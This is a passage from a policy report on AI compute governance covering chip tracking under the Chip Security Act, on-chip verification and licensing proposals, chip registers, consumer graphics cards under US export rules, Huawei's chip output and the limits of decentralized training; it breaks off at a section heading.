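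The reply is that different sites need different checks. Chips in offline data centers can't respond to a distant server, and an American cloud company with its own staff on site presents less risk than a reseller founded last year. The June text lets Commerce vary the mechanism by region and company according to the risk of diversion. Exporters could choose the easiest mechanism only if Commerce's rule allowed it.

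This is a good defence of flexibility, but it relies heavily on Commerce. The committee's version required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text ties the requirement to Commerce's recommendations, so a cautious report after 210 days could lead to a weak rule. A minimum standard would reduce that risk without forcing one method on everyone. Congress could, for instance, accept company statements only for data centers the company itself runs, and require audits wherever chips can't reply to signals.

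### Announced and surprise audits

One weakness of the audits is that the bill calls them "periodic" but doesn't require them to be unannounced. Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, argues that the people under inspection could move incriminating items before the auditors arrive, and contrasts this with nuclear inspections, which include surprise visits. The bill also doesn't specify who would carry out the audits or how often.

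The interval between checks matters as much as the warning. Suppose auditors visit once a year and a shipment of 8,500 H100s leaves for China the day after a visit. Those chips could finish a training run of 1e26 FLOP before the next visit. A daily location check would show a problem within about a day.

In the bill's defence, "periodic" checks could still be unannounced. Commerce could write random visits into its regulations, or accept audits only if they came at short notice. Visits abroad need the host government's cooperation and access to private buildings, so some warning may be unavoidable. Even an announced visit would force a smuggler to bring the real chips back or show convincing substitutes.

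Prosecutors allege that smugglers have already tried the second option. According to the Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act*, defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. A surprise visit would leave less time for this, but it could still fail if the dummies were already in place and the auditor only read the labels. The signed replies that Avellar and Grunewald suggest for inspections would expose dummy servers even if smugglers had a week's warning. The June text would allow Commerce to require both surprise visits and signed replies, but would not oblige it to require either.

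## Chips that would record what they compute

Location checks and inspections can't show whether a chip is training a model or forecasting the weather, so some researchers have proposed chips that store evidence of what they compute for an inspector to read later. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) by Yonadav Shavit, whose title refers to a language model, presents the most detailed early design.

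### Fingerprints of a model

Training works by adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds part of the weights, and that part changes with every training step. Shavit's scheme uses this as evidence:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days in his calculations, the chip's firmware pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the owner's storage.
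2. The firmware calculates a hash of the copy, a short code that serves as its fingerprint. The fingerprint stays on the chip, or the chip signs it and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
3. The developer keeps a record of the training, which includes the data in the order of use, the settings, and full copies of the weights saved along the way.
4. The inspector chooses chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the fingerprints.
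5. For each fingerprint, the developer must produce a training record that leads to those weights.
6. The inspector tests the record by repeating short stretches of the training, and then checks whether the training broke a rule.

The timing of the saved copies has to be random because an owner who knew when the next one was due could load other weights first. Repeating the whole training would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector repeats only some of the stretches between saved copies. The results only have to match approximately, because small hardware errors make two runs of the same training diverge.

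An inspector could learn much more from a genuine record than from a chip's location. The record would show the total compute used and whether the training data included code for cyberattacks, and it would let the inspector test the finished model.

The hardest part is verifying that the record is genuine. Researchers have already fooled an earlier method, called proof of learning, which was meant to let a developer prove that it trained a model. Shavit's inspector would face a stronger opponent, who has the true record to work from and might spend more on faking a record than on the training itself. He leaves a secure method to future research. As a partial defence, he suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when nobody knows which weights the chips will copy. This works poorly for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the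 data during training.

Shavit also found no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as weather forecasting, so he would exempt some chips from monitoring at first. The inspector could then vouch only for the monitored chips.

### Why a small sample is enough

An inspector needs to find only one chip with evidence of a forbidden run. If a share *p* of all chips holds such evidence and the inspector draws *k* chips at random, then:

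chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose 1% of chips hold evidence. Each draw misses with a probability of 0.99, and 300 draws all miss with a probability of 0.99^300, or about 0.05. The inspector therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one. It hardly matters whether the total is 30,000 chips or 3 million, as long as the share is the same. Smaller shares need larger samples:

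| Share of chips with evidence | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. A 90-day run of 1e26 FLOP on 32,500 H100s would involve 0.16% of them, so an inspector drawing at random from all the world's chips would need about 1,860 draws. A 90-day run of 1e25 FLOP would use a tenth as many H100s, so the inspector would need about ten times as many draws.

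These figures assume that every chip in the run holds useful evidence. With one fingerprint every ten days on average, about 5% of chips would have none after a month. Fingerprints from before the run passed the legal threshold are also not evidence of a violation, because the developer could have stopped before reaching it. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold, though an inspector could plan for a lower multiple.

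Shavit estimated how many inspectors it would take to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 1e25 FLOP, anywhere in the world, within 30 days of its end. Assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he calculated that this would require 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, compared with the International Atomic Energy Agency's 280 inspectors in 2021. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million chips, about double Shavit's assumption, which would raise the number of inspectors to about 470 at the same chip speed. That would still be a small agency, but detecting a run 30 days after it ends would be too late to stop anyone from copying the model.

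The scheme could also help with a run split among several companies. In the earlier example of ten companies that each rented 400 H100s, a regulator had to discover that the ten were connected. With fingerprints, any one of the 4,000 chips could lead to the record of the whole run. But the inspector would have to pool all owners' chips and draw about 15,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding one from the run.

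### Meters, licences and limits on links

Other proposals record less, or restrict the chip instead of leaving evidence for an inspector:

| Proposal | What the chip measures | Who uses the result | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight fingerprints | Weights in memory at random moments | An inspector | Paper |
| Usage meter | Operations performed | The owner today; a regulator if it could trust the count | Basic counters in products, secure meters on paper |
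| Expiring licence | Work done under the current licence | The chip, which stops or slows down | Paper, with similar commercial products |
| Limit on links | Connections to other chips and their speed | The chip, which restricts the connection | Paper |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | Data and instructions entering and leaving the chip | A second processor, which can send summaries to others | Detailed design, with prototypes of some parts |

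**Usage meters.** The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and data traffic, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Nvidia built them to find faults, and software can access them through the firmware, so a regulator couldn't rely on them if the owner wanted to cheat. The paper cites an estimate that secure mechanisms of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would be another four years before enough chips had them.

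Even an accurate meter gives only one chip's total. To apply a threshold to a training run, someone has to add up the totals from all the chips that worked on the same model, without counting any work twice. A high total could also come from work other than AI training, such as weather forecasting.

**Expiring licences.** *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes how a licence can be a digital key that unlocks a set amount of work. The chip then stops or slows down until the owner gets another key. In a version from the research organisation RAND, the chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance. An owner could avoid a remote order to stop by blocking messages to the chip, but that wouldn't renew an expired licence.

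Licences would also limit the size of a run. A licence for 3.1e21 FLOP would last an H100 about 90 days at 40% of its peak speed, so a developer would need about 32,500 licences to reach 1e26 FLOP. The issuer would probably notice a request that large.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes adding licences through a firmware update, which some existing chips could support within a year. According to the paper, attackers could defeat this version, but they would probably need expensive equipment and struggle to repeat the attack on thousands of chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes building new chips with thousands of small circuits, each of which would block essential operations without a valid licence. Each circuit would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add less than 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion transistors.

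Both versions depend on the licence issuer. Anyone who stole its signing key could unlock chips, and a long outage at the issuer could stop honest owners' work.

Companies already sell hardware with similar locks. Intel On Demand unlocks processor features for paying customers, and Nvidia used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on one of its gaming cards. Neither lock had to withstand a government's attempts to bypass it to train a forbidden model.

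Chips training one model together exchange a lot of data, and an H100 can send and receive 900 gigabytes per second over its fastest links. One proposal, which grew out of a BIS request for comments, would let a chip communicate at full speed only within an approved group and limit it to less than 1 gigabyte per second with any other chip. The limit wouldn't depend on detecting what kind of work the chip was doing.

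Nobody seems to have worked out which limit would prevent the largest training runs without harming ordinary supercomputing. The limit would also become less useful as developers learn to train with less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the version built into chips as speculative, the lowest grade on its scale.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious design combines most of these functions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor, called a "guarantee processor", between the chip and the outside world. If someone tried to open the case, the case would erase the secret keys inside and could also permanently disable the chip.

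The guarantee processor would issue signed receipts for the chip's work. Suppose three chips contribute 2e21, 3e21 and 1e21 FLOP to a model. Their processors could combine the receipts into a total of 6e21 FLOP, and a regulator would learn only that the model took less than 1e22 FLOP. An owner could also account for all of its chips' capacity, including idle time, to show that none of it went into a forbidden run. A weather service could use the same method to prove that it had trained no AI models.

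The owner could use the system only to prove such claims, or the guarantee processor could enforce rules by blocking work that would break them. It might also require a firmware update every three months and stop the chip if the owner didn't install it.

Receipts record the computation but not its purpose, so they don't show whether someone is looking for software flaws to repair them or to exploit them. A developer could also train several models separately, each below the threshold, and combine them into a larger system. Petrie and colleagues think separate training would make the system less capable, and they suggest stricter thresholds and reports on each run to address the remaining risk.

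They expect a high standard of physical security to take several years to achieve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still called the devices conceptual. Developers have since shown prototypes of tamper-proof hardware, and a job advertisement by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong described a company, TamperSec, that is developing secure enclosures for AI hardware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also consider adding parts to existing machines. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would still run for years with few or no guarantees.

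No law appears to require any of these mechanisms. As of April 2026, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act concerns where chips go, not what they compute.

### Security, privacy and misuse

The main security objection is that the owner has the chip and can spend months attacking it. Attacks have repeatedly succeeded against Intel's SGX, which isolates sensitive code on ordinary processors. Shavit accepts that a well-equipped owner can defeat a chip's protections but argues that most physical attacks leave damage an inspector can find. This is a good reason to combine recording with inspections, though inspections offer little protection against a flaw that someone can exploit through software.

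Rival governments also have to worry that a chip's maker could hide a weakness in it. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the designs and taking sample chips apart to check that they match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker.

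One proposed device would record hashes of all data that enters or leaves a data center, and each side could check the other's work. An inspector could later demand the data behind a random sample of hashes. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 requests would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The device exists only as a design. It would make it hard to smuggle a finished model out of the building, but it would not prevent the training itself.

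A model's weights and training data are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so Shavit's proposal limits what the inspector sees. The developer would initially hand over only hashes, which don't reveal the files behind them. The two sides would then repeat parts of the training on a mutually trusted cluster with no outside connection, and the inspector would see only the result. Shavit concedes that maintaining such a cluster could be difficult.

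David Dalrymple, who originated the idea of flexible guarantees, gave a talk, *flexHEG* (2025), presenting hardware that would be secure without giving anyone a covert way to watch its owner. In his original vision, no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions couldn't achieve this, because they would need occasional inspections, and inspectors need a list of owners and addresses.

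The most serious objection to licences and enforced rules is that a government that controlled them could shut down the data centers of a foreign rival or a company it disliked. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have significant potential for abuse. They suggest that several major states should have to approve each rule, and that chips should always allow small clusters and certain harmless work. They also propose a version that only proves claims and can't stop a chip from running.

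The version without enforcement answers the objection best because it has no switch for anyone to misuse, although a government could still force owners to reveal information. The promise of shared control is a weaker answer. Petrie and colleagues admit that early devices probably couldn't restrict what later updates do, so whoever controlled the updates could remove the safeguards.

### The register

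Random sampling can find only chips on the inspector's list, so it would miss 32,500 H100s that a developer kept off it. Shavit therefore wants a directory that links every AI chip to its owner. Governments would count chips at the factories and follow each one to its final buyer. Fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. After the first sale, owners would report resales and losses.

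*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip, which would give each seller a reason to check the next buyer. Random inspections would reveal when an owner no longer had a listed chip. A regulator would have to compare the list with the factories' output to find out how many chips had never been listed, and the comparison wouldn't show where those chips were.

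*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a register of chip owners and locations highly feasible within a year. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included a register of chip locations, but only three included expiring licences.

Registering new chips is easier than finding those already sold. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Epoch AI had to rely on public information, so a legal duty to register would probably identify many of these. Smugglers, however, would have a strong incentive to ignore that duty. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about 20 times what a 90-day run of 1e26 FLOP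 needs.

Satellites could find some unregistered sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work suggesting that satellites reliably detect data centers above ten megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A site with 32,500 H100s would be well above that level, but satellites might miss one with the 3,250 needed to reach the EU's threshold in 90 days. A larger run could also stay hidden if its owner split it among several small sites, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that this takes more chips in total, which makes them harder to keep off a register.

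## Hardware without trackers: consumer cards, older chips and chips made elsewhere

Most of the world's computing hardware contains no tracker. The proposed US tracking law leaves out graphics cards for gaming and desktop work. It also wouldn't add trackers to most chips already abroad, and it can't force Huawei to build location checks into its chips.

### How US law treats a gaming card

A note to category 3A090 of the US control list separates consumer cards from data-center chips. A data-center chip can fall into the category's main tier because of its TPP or its performance density. A chip not designed or marketed for data centers falls into that tier only if its TPP is 4,800 or more.

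The note matters because gaming chips pack a lot of computing power into little silicon. Nvidia's published speeds and chip sizes give these figures for its fastest gaming cards and the reduced "D" versions it made for China:

| Card | TPP | Performance density | In category 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 D | about 4,700 | 7.7 | No |
| RTX 5090 | about 6,700 | 8.9 | Yes |
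| RTX 5090 D and D V2 | about 4,750 | 6.3 | No |

Nvidia cut the 4090's TPP by 11% and the 5090's by 29% to get the D models below 4,800. All of these cards still exceed the density limit of 5.92, so even the D models would need a licence for China if Nvidia sold them for data centers.

TPP doesn't measure memory, and the first 5090 D kept the original's 32 gigabytes. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Intel was telling Chinese customers they would need a licence for chips with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more. The V2, which replaced the first 5090 D that August, has 24 gigabytes of slower memory, with a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second, just under that threshold.

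Exporters can still send a consumer card above 4,800 abroad under a licence exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the exception, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), in 2023 and split it in two the next year. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) explains that an exporter using NAC for China or another listed country must notify BIS and wait 25 days for an answer. The second exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), requires no notice and covers exports to certain other countries, such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. Both require a written purchase order. Neither allows exports of a 4090 to Russia or Iran, because general restrictions on sanctioned countries override them, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

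These rules still appear to be in force. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, which summarises a later amendment, still lists 4,800 and 1,600 among the TPP thresholds. Holland & Knight lists two licence exceptions that the November 2026 rule removed, and neither is NAC or ACA.

The new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil apply to everything in category 3A090, and the ACA exception did not cover those five countries in 2024. Unless BIS has since widened the exception, an American shop might now need a licence to send an RTX 5090 to a gamer in Singapore but not to one in Vietnam.

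In its January 2026 policy on China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set speed and memory limits for case-by-case review, and both the H200 and the 5090 are below them. An exporter could therefore get a licence to sell China an H200, which has more than twice the 5090's TPP, while Nvidia was still slowing down its gaming cards to avoid needing a licence.

The control on rented computing power also covers consumer cards in category 3A090. According to the list of covered items in the National Law Review, about 2,270 RTX 4090s or 1,790 RTX 5090s would exceed the limit of 12 million TPP. A data center that bought only RTX 5090 Ds would stay outside the control at any size, because those cards aren't in the category.

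### What the Chip Security Act leaves out

The Chip Security Act originally did not distinguish between gaming and data-center products. The May 2025 House text covered chips by export category, and PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high end GPUs* pointed out that this included the RTX 4090. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee let the Commerce Department narrow the law to products marketed for AI data centers.

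The June 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives leaves Commerce less choice. It excludes any chip or product "not designed or marketed for use in a data center" and directs Commerce to keep updating the definition so that it covers only data-center products. The House Rules Committee (2026) also published a separate amendment on chip exports with the same exclusion. Under this wording, neither the 4090 nor the 5090 would need tracking, even where exporting the card requires a licence.

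The exclusion is probably still in the final defence bill, since Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported only minimal changes.

The test depends on what the maker designed and advertised the card for, regardless of how the buyer plans to use it. Nvidia's software licence for gaming cards forbids most use in data centers, which supports the classification, but a buyer can still put eight 4090s in a rack.

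### Speed, memory and links

Consumer cards offer a lot of arithmetic for the money. They are much weaker at holding a large model and at exchanging data with other chips:

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 (workstation) | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training speed at 16 bits, trillion FLOP per second | 165 | 210 | about 500 | 989 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 24 | 32 | 96 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 1,008 | 1,792 | 1,792 | 3,350 |
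| Fastest link to other chips, gigabytes per second | 64 | 128 | 128 | 900 |
| Maximum power, watts | 450 | 575 | 600 | 700 |
| Approximate price when new | $1,600 | $2,000 | $8,500 | $25,000–$30,000 |

The speed and power figures come from the manufacturer. The gaming card prices are Nvidia's launch prices, and shops have often charged much more.

A 4090 has a third of an H100's TPP but only a sixth of its training speed. Training usually multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the results in 32 bits to limit rounding errors, and Nvidia's gaming cards do this at half speed. TPP is based on a chip's fastest mode, which for the 4090 is 8-bit arithmetic at full speed. The export measure therefore overstates the usefulness of gaming cards for training by about a factor of two.

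Six 4090s match the 16-bit speed of one H100. At launch prices they cost about $9,600, well under half the price of an H100, but they draw 2,700 watts compared with its 700.

Memory is a harder limit for large models. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter to hold the weights and their updates and running averages. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs 1.6 terabytes, which fills 20 H100s or 67 RTX 4090s. The 4090s also exchange results over links with a fourteenth of the H100's capacity, so they sit idle more of the time.

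The RTX PRO 6000, a desktop card for engineers and designers, fits the legal categories poorly. It has half the H100's training speed but more memory. Nvidia sells workstation and server editions with the same chip. Under the June text, the workstation edition seems to escape tracking, though Commerce might argue that a chip sold in both forms was designed for data centers.

### A training run on 26,000 gaming cards

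Suppose a developer wants to reach 1e25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, in 90 days on RTX 4090s. Because of the slower links, assume that the cards achieve 30% of their peak speed instead of 40%:

1e25 ÷ (165 trillion × 0.30 × 7,776,000 seconds) ≈ 26,000 cards

At 450 watts each, the cards alone would draw about 12 megawatts. They would cost around $42 million at the launch price. About 3,250 H100s running at 40% of peak could do the same work on 2.3 megawatts, but they would cost $80 million to $100 million. The gaming cards need many more host computers, which would offset part of the saving. Electricity for the cards would add only about $2 million over 90 days at $80 per megawatt-hour.

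A single site of this size would be hard to hide. It might draw 17 megawatts or more with host computers and cooling, and satellites can reliably detect data centers that draw at least ten. Somebody would also have to buy 26,000 top-end cards within a few months, which distributors would notice.

Small groups of cards would not attract that attention. Two hundred 4090s draw 90 kilowatts and fit in an ordinary commercial building. In 90 days they could do about 7.7e22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. A developer would need 130 such groups to match the large site, and the groups would have to train one model together over the internet, which is much harder than training in one building.

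The result depends a good deal on the assumptions. If the slow links held the cards to 15% of peak, the developer would need 52,000 of them. With workstation cards running at 30% of peak, it would need about 8,600. Those would draw only 5 megawatts, so satellites might miss the site, and an investigator would have to rely mainly on purchase records for about $73 million of cards.

### Who uses consumer cards for AI, and how many exist

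AI developers in China bought the 5090 D V2 because they couldn't get Nvidia's better chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* (2026). Nvidia intended the card for gamers and 3D artists. On 15 May 2026 the Chinese government reportedly added it to a list of goods banned at customs, as part of its effort to make companies buy Chinese chips. So Beijing, rather than Washington, may have cut off one of the main legal supplies of consumer cards for Chinese AI work.

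In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese workshops were taking apart thousands of Nvidia gaming cards a month and moving the main components to new circuit boards for AI work. Neither Nvidia nor an American exporter has any record of these conversions.

Elsewhere, the best-documented uses are adapting and running models that are already trained. In *QLoRA* (2023), Tim Dettmers and colleagues adapted a model with 33 billion parameters in under 12 hours on one consumer card. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai also rent out gaming cards by the hour. This work takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a large training run, and FLOP thresholds were not meant to catch it.

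Nobody publishes a count of the consumer cards in use. Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, put sales of desktop graphics cards at about 35 million in 2024, but most of those are much slower than an RTX 4090. Steam, a games shop, reported 132 million monthly users in 2021, and about 1% of the computers in its 2024 and 2025 surveys had a 4090. This suggests a rough total of 1.3 million 4090s.

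That estimate is crude because it assumes that surveyed computers are typical and that each user has one, and it leaves out cards that never run a game. At 165 trillion FLOP per second each, 1.3 million cards have the same peak training speed as about 217,000 H100s, or a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. But the smuggled chips are probably in data centers, while the gaming cards are scattered across more than a million homes and offices.

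### Data-center chips sold before a mandate

Many chips would already be in use when a tracking mandate began. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, and companies will install many more before a US rule takes effect, possibly in December 2027.

Because the June text covers only new shipments and transfers, an operator in Malaysia that bought its chips in 2025 and keeps them would not have to do anything. If it sold them to another Malaysian company after the rule took effect, the requirement would apply to that transfer. The rental control is stricter on old hardware, since it can apply when an operator merely starts serving different customers.

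How easily Nvidia could add a location check depends mainly on whether a chip can sign a reply with its own key. Nvidia describes the H100 as its first graphics processor with confidential computing, the set of features that includes this kind of attestation:

| Chip | Announced | Could software add a signed location check? | Chips for 1e26 FLOP in 90 days | Power of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
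| A100 | 2020 | Doubtful | 103,000 | 41 megawatts |
| H100 | 2022 | Yes, as researchers have demonstrated | 32,500 | 23 megawatts |
| B200 | 2024 | Yes, Nvidia's software already supports attestation | 14,300 | 14 megawatts |

The last two columns assume 40% of peak 16-bit performance. A server could still time the reply of the computer that holds an A100, as one of the trials described earlier did with an older V100. But the owner could move the chip and leave the computer behind.

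Even where an update is possible, the owner has to install it. Honest companies might do so for a discount or a simpler licence, but a company with smuggled H100s would have strong reasons to refuse. The best approach is probably for Nvidia or BIS to make updating old chips a condition of buying new ones, much as Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to use its fleet software. That would work on few customers other than those who keep growing and need American chips.

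Old chips stop being competitive well before they stop working. A B200 is about seven times as fast as an A100 and does nearly three times as much work per watt. This lowers the rental prices of older chips. An H100 that rented for as much as $8 an hour in 2023 was available for around $2 by late 2024, though growing supply also contributed to the drop, and strong demand can raise the price again.

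Physical wear is slower. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year from the study cited earlier, 98% of chips would still work after five years. Heavier use may wear them out faster. Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. If each faulty chip had needed replacing, the replacement rate would be about 6% a year, and nearly three-quarters of the chips would still work after five years.

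The untracked share of the world's computing power should therefore shrink quickly even if nobody updates old chips. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that total AI computing power was doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, the chips in use when a mandate began would supply less than a tenth of the total two years later. If the total doubled only once a year, they would supply a quarter.

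If untracked chips make up a falling share of total computing power, that helps a government that wants to know about the very largest training runs, because those tend to use the newest hardware. It helps much less against smuggling, because chips already in China stay as fast as they were when American companies build bigger data centers, and reaching a fixed threshold such as 1e26 FLOP will take no more chips in 2029 than it does today.

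### Chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers

An American tracking law can reach a chip through its designer or exporter, but a Huawei chip made and used in China has no American designer or exporter. BIS still claims some authority over these chips. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D could break US export rules, because the chips were probably made with American technology. That warning may deter a buyer in Malaysia, but it doesn't help BIS locate the chips.

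Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Bloomberg also reported that Huawei expected to make up to 1.6 million dies (single pieces of processor silicon) across the whole Ascend line. Each 910C contains two dies.

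A 910C can perform about 780 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second at peak, 79% as many as an H100. If Huawei met its plan, the 600,000 chips from that one year would equal about 470,000 H100s. That is around 70% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025.

Sales figures suggest a somewhat lower number. Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia în plină vizită*, a Romanian article based on *Financial Times* reporting, says Huawei's AI chip sales should grow by at least 60% in 2026. If the number of chips grew by 60% from 200,000 or 300,000, Huawei would make between 320,000 and 480,000 this year. These figures are uncertain because revenue is a poor guide to quantity when prices and models change, and Huawei has been introducing a newer generation of chips.

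Demand in China is also shifting toward domestic chips. The article cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chinese suppliers will sell about $21 billion of AI chips at home in 2026, compared with the just over $17 billion Nvidia earned in China in its 2025 financial year. The bank expects the market to reach $67 billion by 2030, with 86% going to Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-center chips there in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them.

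These chips are less capable than their raw speed suggests, because developers also need mature software and enough high-bandwidth memory, which China has struggled to make. But Z.ai's reported one-gigawatt site suggests that Chinese companies can now build very large systems without Nvidia. At 40% of peak speed, about 41,000 910Cs could finish a training run of 1e26 FLOP in 90 days. A year's output of 600,000 chips would supply more than 14 such clusters.

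How much untracked hardware matters depends on a government's aim. No check on American chips can keep Huawei's chips from Chinese developers, so the export controls that matter here are those on chipmaking equipment and memory. A government that only wants to know about large training runs still has some evidence, because a gigawatt data center is visible to satellites whoever made its chips. It would need China's agreement to learn what happens inside a data center there.

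Chinese chips also affect what the United States can demand of buyers elsewhere. If tracking makes American chips less attractive, some customers may choose Huawei. For this reason, the June text requires Commerce to assess foreign competitors every year and allows a waiver. The threat seems limited for now because Huawei has more than enough customers at home, but it would grow if Chinese production caught up with Chinese demand.

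### Whether tracking should cover consumer cards

The case for covering consumer cards is that some share a chip design with data-center cards. Nvidia uses the same design in its 4090 gaming card and its L40S data-center card, and BIS controls both. If only the L40S had a tracker, buyers with something to hide would have a reason to switch to the 4090. Chinese developers have already used gaming cards when they couldn't get anything better.

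Performance also keeps rising. The 5090 trains 27% faster than the 4090 and has a third more memory, and the workstation card is much closer to an H100. An exclusion that seems harmless today could become a serious gap in two or three generations, especially since Congress would have written it into law with no upper limit on speed.

However, a rule on consumer cards would affect a huge number of people who have nothing to do with large AI models. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) quotes Brian Mast, one of the strongest supporters of tighter chip controls, as saying that if the issue were only Xbox games, Nvidia could sell to anyone it wanted. Privacy is also a bigger problem than with data-center chips, because locating a gaming card usually reveals somebody's home rather than a company's business address.

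A rule could limit the burden by covering only cards with a TPP of at least 4,800. Even so, gaming computers are switched off for much of the day, and owners resell their cards without telling anyone. If 5% of 1.3 million cards failed to respond in a given week, inspectors would have 65,000 unexplained cases, nearly all of them innocent.

Software limits on gaming cards have also worked poorly. In 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on its RTX 3060, then accidentally released a driver that removed the restriction. By 2022 mining programs had overcome the limit on most later cards too. A consumer product has millions of owners, and one who finds a weakness can share it with all the others.

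Consumer cards contribute little to the largest training runs. Matching the estimated 5e26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 in 90 days would take nearly 600 megawatts of power and about 1.3 million RTX 4090s, as many as the Steam figures suggest exist. The cards are better suited to small specialised models and to running models that somebody else trained. Those uses can be dangerous, but a location check wouldn't reveal them.

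The exclusion seems right for cards sold one at a time to gamers, but it is harder to defend for workstation cards and bulk orders. Sellers could report any order above, say, 500 cards with a TPP of at least 4,800. That would cover the 26,000-card site without putting trackers in people's homes. A buyer could split the order among many shops, as with rentals, but buying 26,000 cards in lots of 499 would take 53 purchases, and the cards would still need 12 megawatts of power.

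## Training across scattered machines, and with less computing power

Spreading the 26,000 gaming cards in the earlier example across 130 small sites would make them much harder to notice, provided they could still train one model together. Several start-ups have trained models over the internet in roughly this way, though with far less computing power. Training methods also improve each year, so developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, and more of them can reach it with hardware that no check covers.

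### Why training chips normally sit close together

To train a large model quickly, a developer runs many copies of it at once, each on different data. After every step the chips calculate how each copy's weights should change, then average the changes so that all the copies stay identical. Each copy's update is about as large as the model. For a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, the exchange takes:

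10 billion × 2 bytes = 20 gigabytes = 160 gigabits, or 160 seconds at 1 gigabit per second

An H100's fastest links could carry the same 20 gigabytes in about 0.02 seconds. Chips in a data center update each other several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Over the slower connection, a run of 100,000 steps would need about six months for the exchanges alone. Even that estimate is optimistic because, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), the usual way of averaging sends about twice the size of the update over each participant's connection.

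The problem is much worse for larger models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek V3, in the ordinary way would take about 5,000 years over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second.

Ordinary training also can't finish a step until every chip has done its part, so one broken machine stops all the others. Meta's training run for Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions of all kinds, or about one every three hours. Meta could restart from a saved copy on spare machines. If training used volunteers' computers, one might disconnect every few minutes, and restarting each time would leave little time for progress.

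### Exchanging results less often

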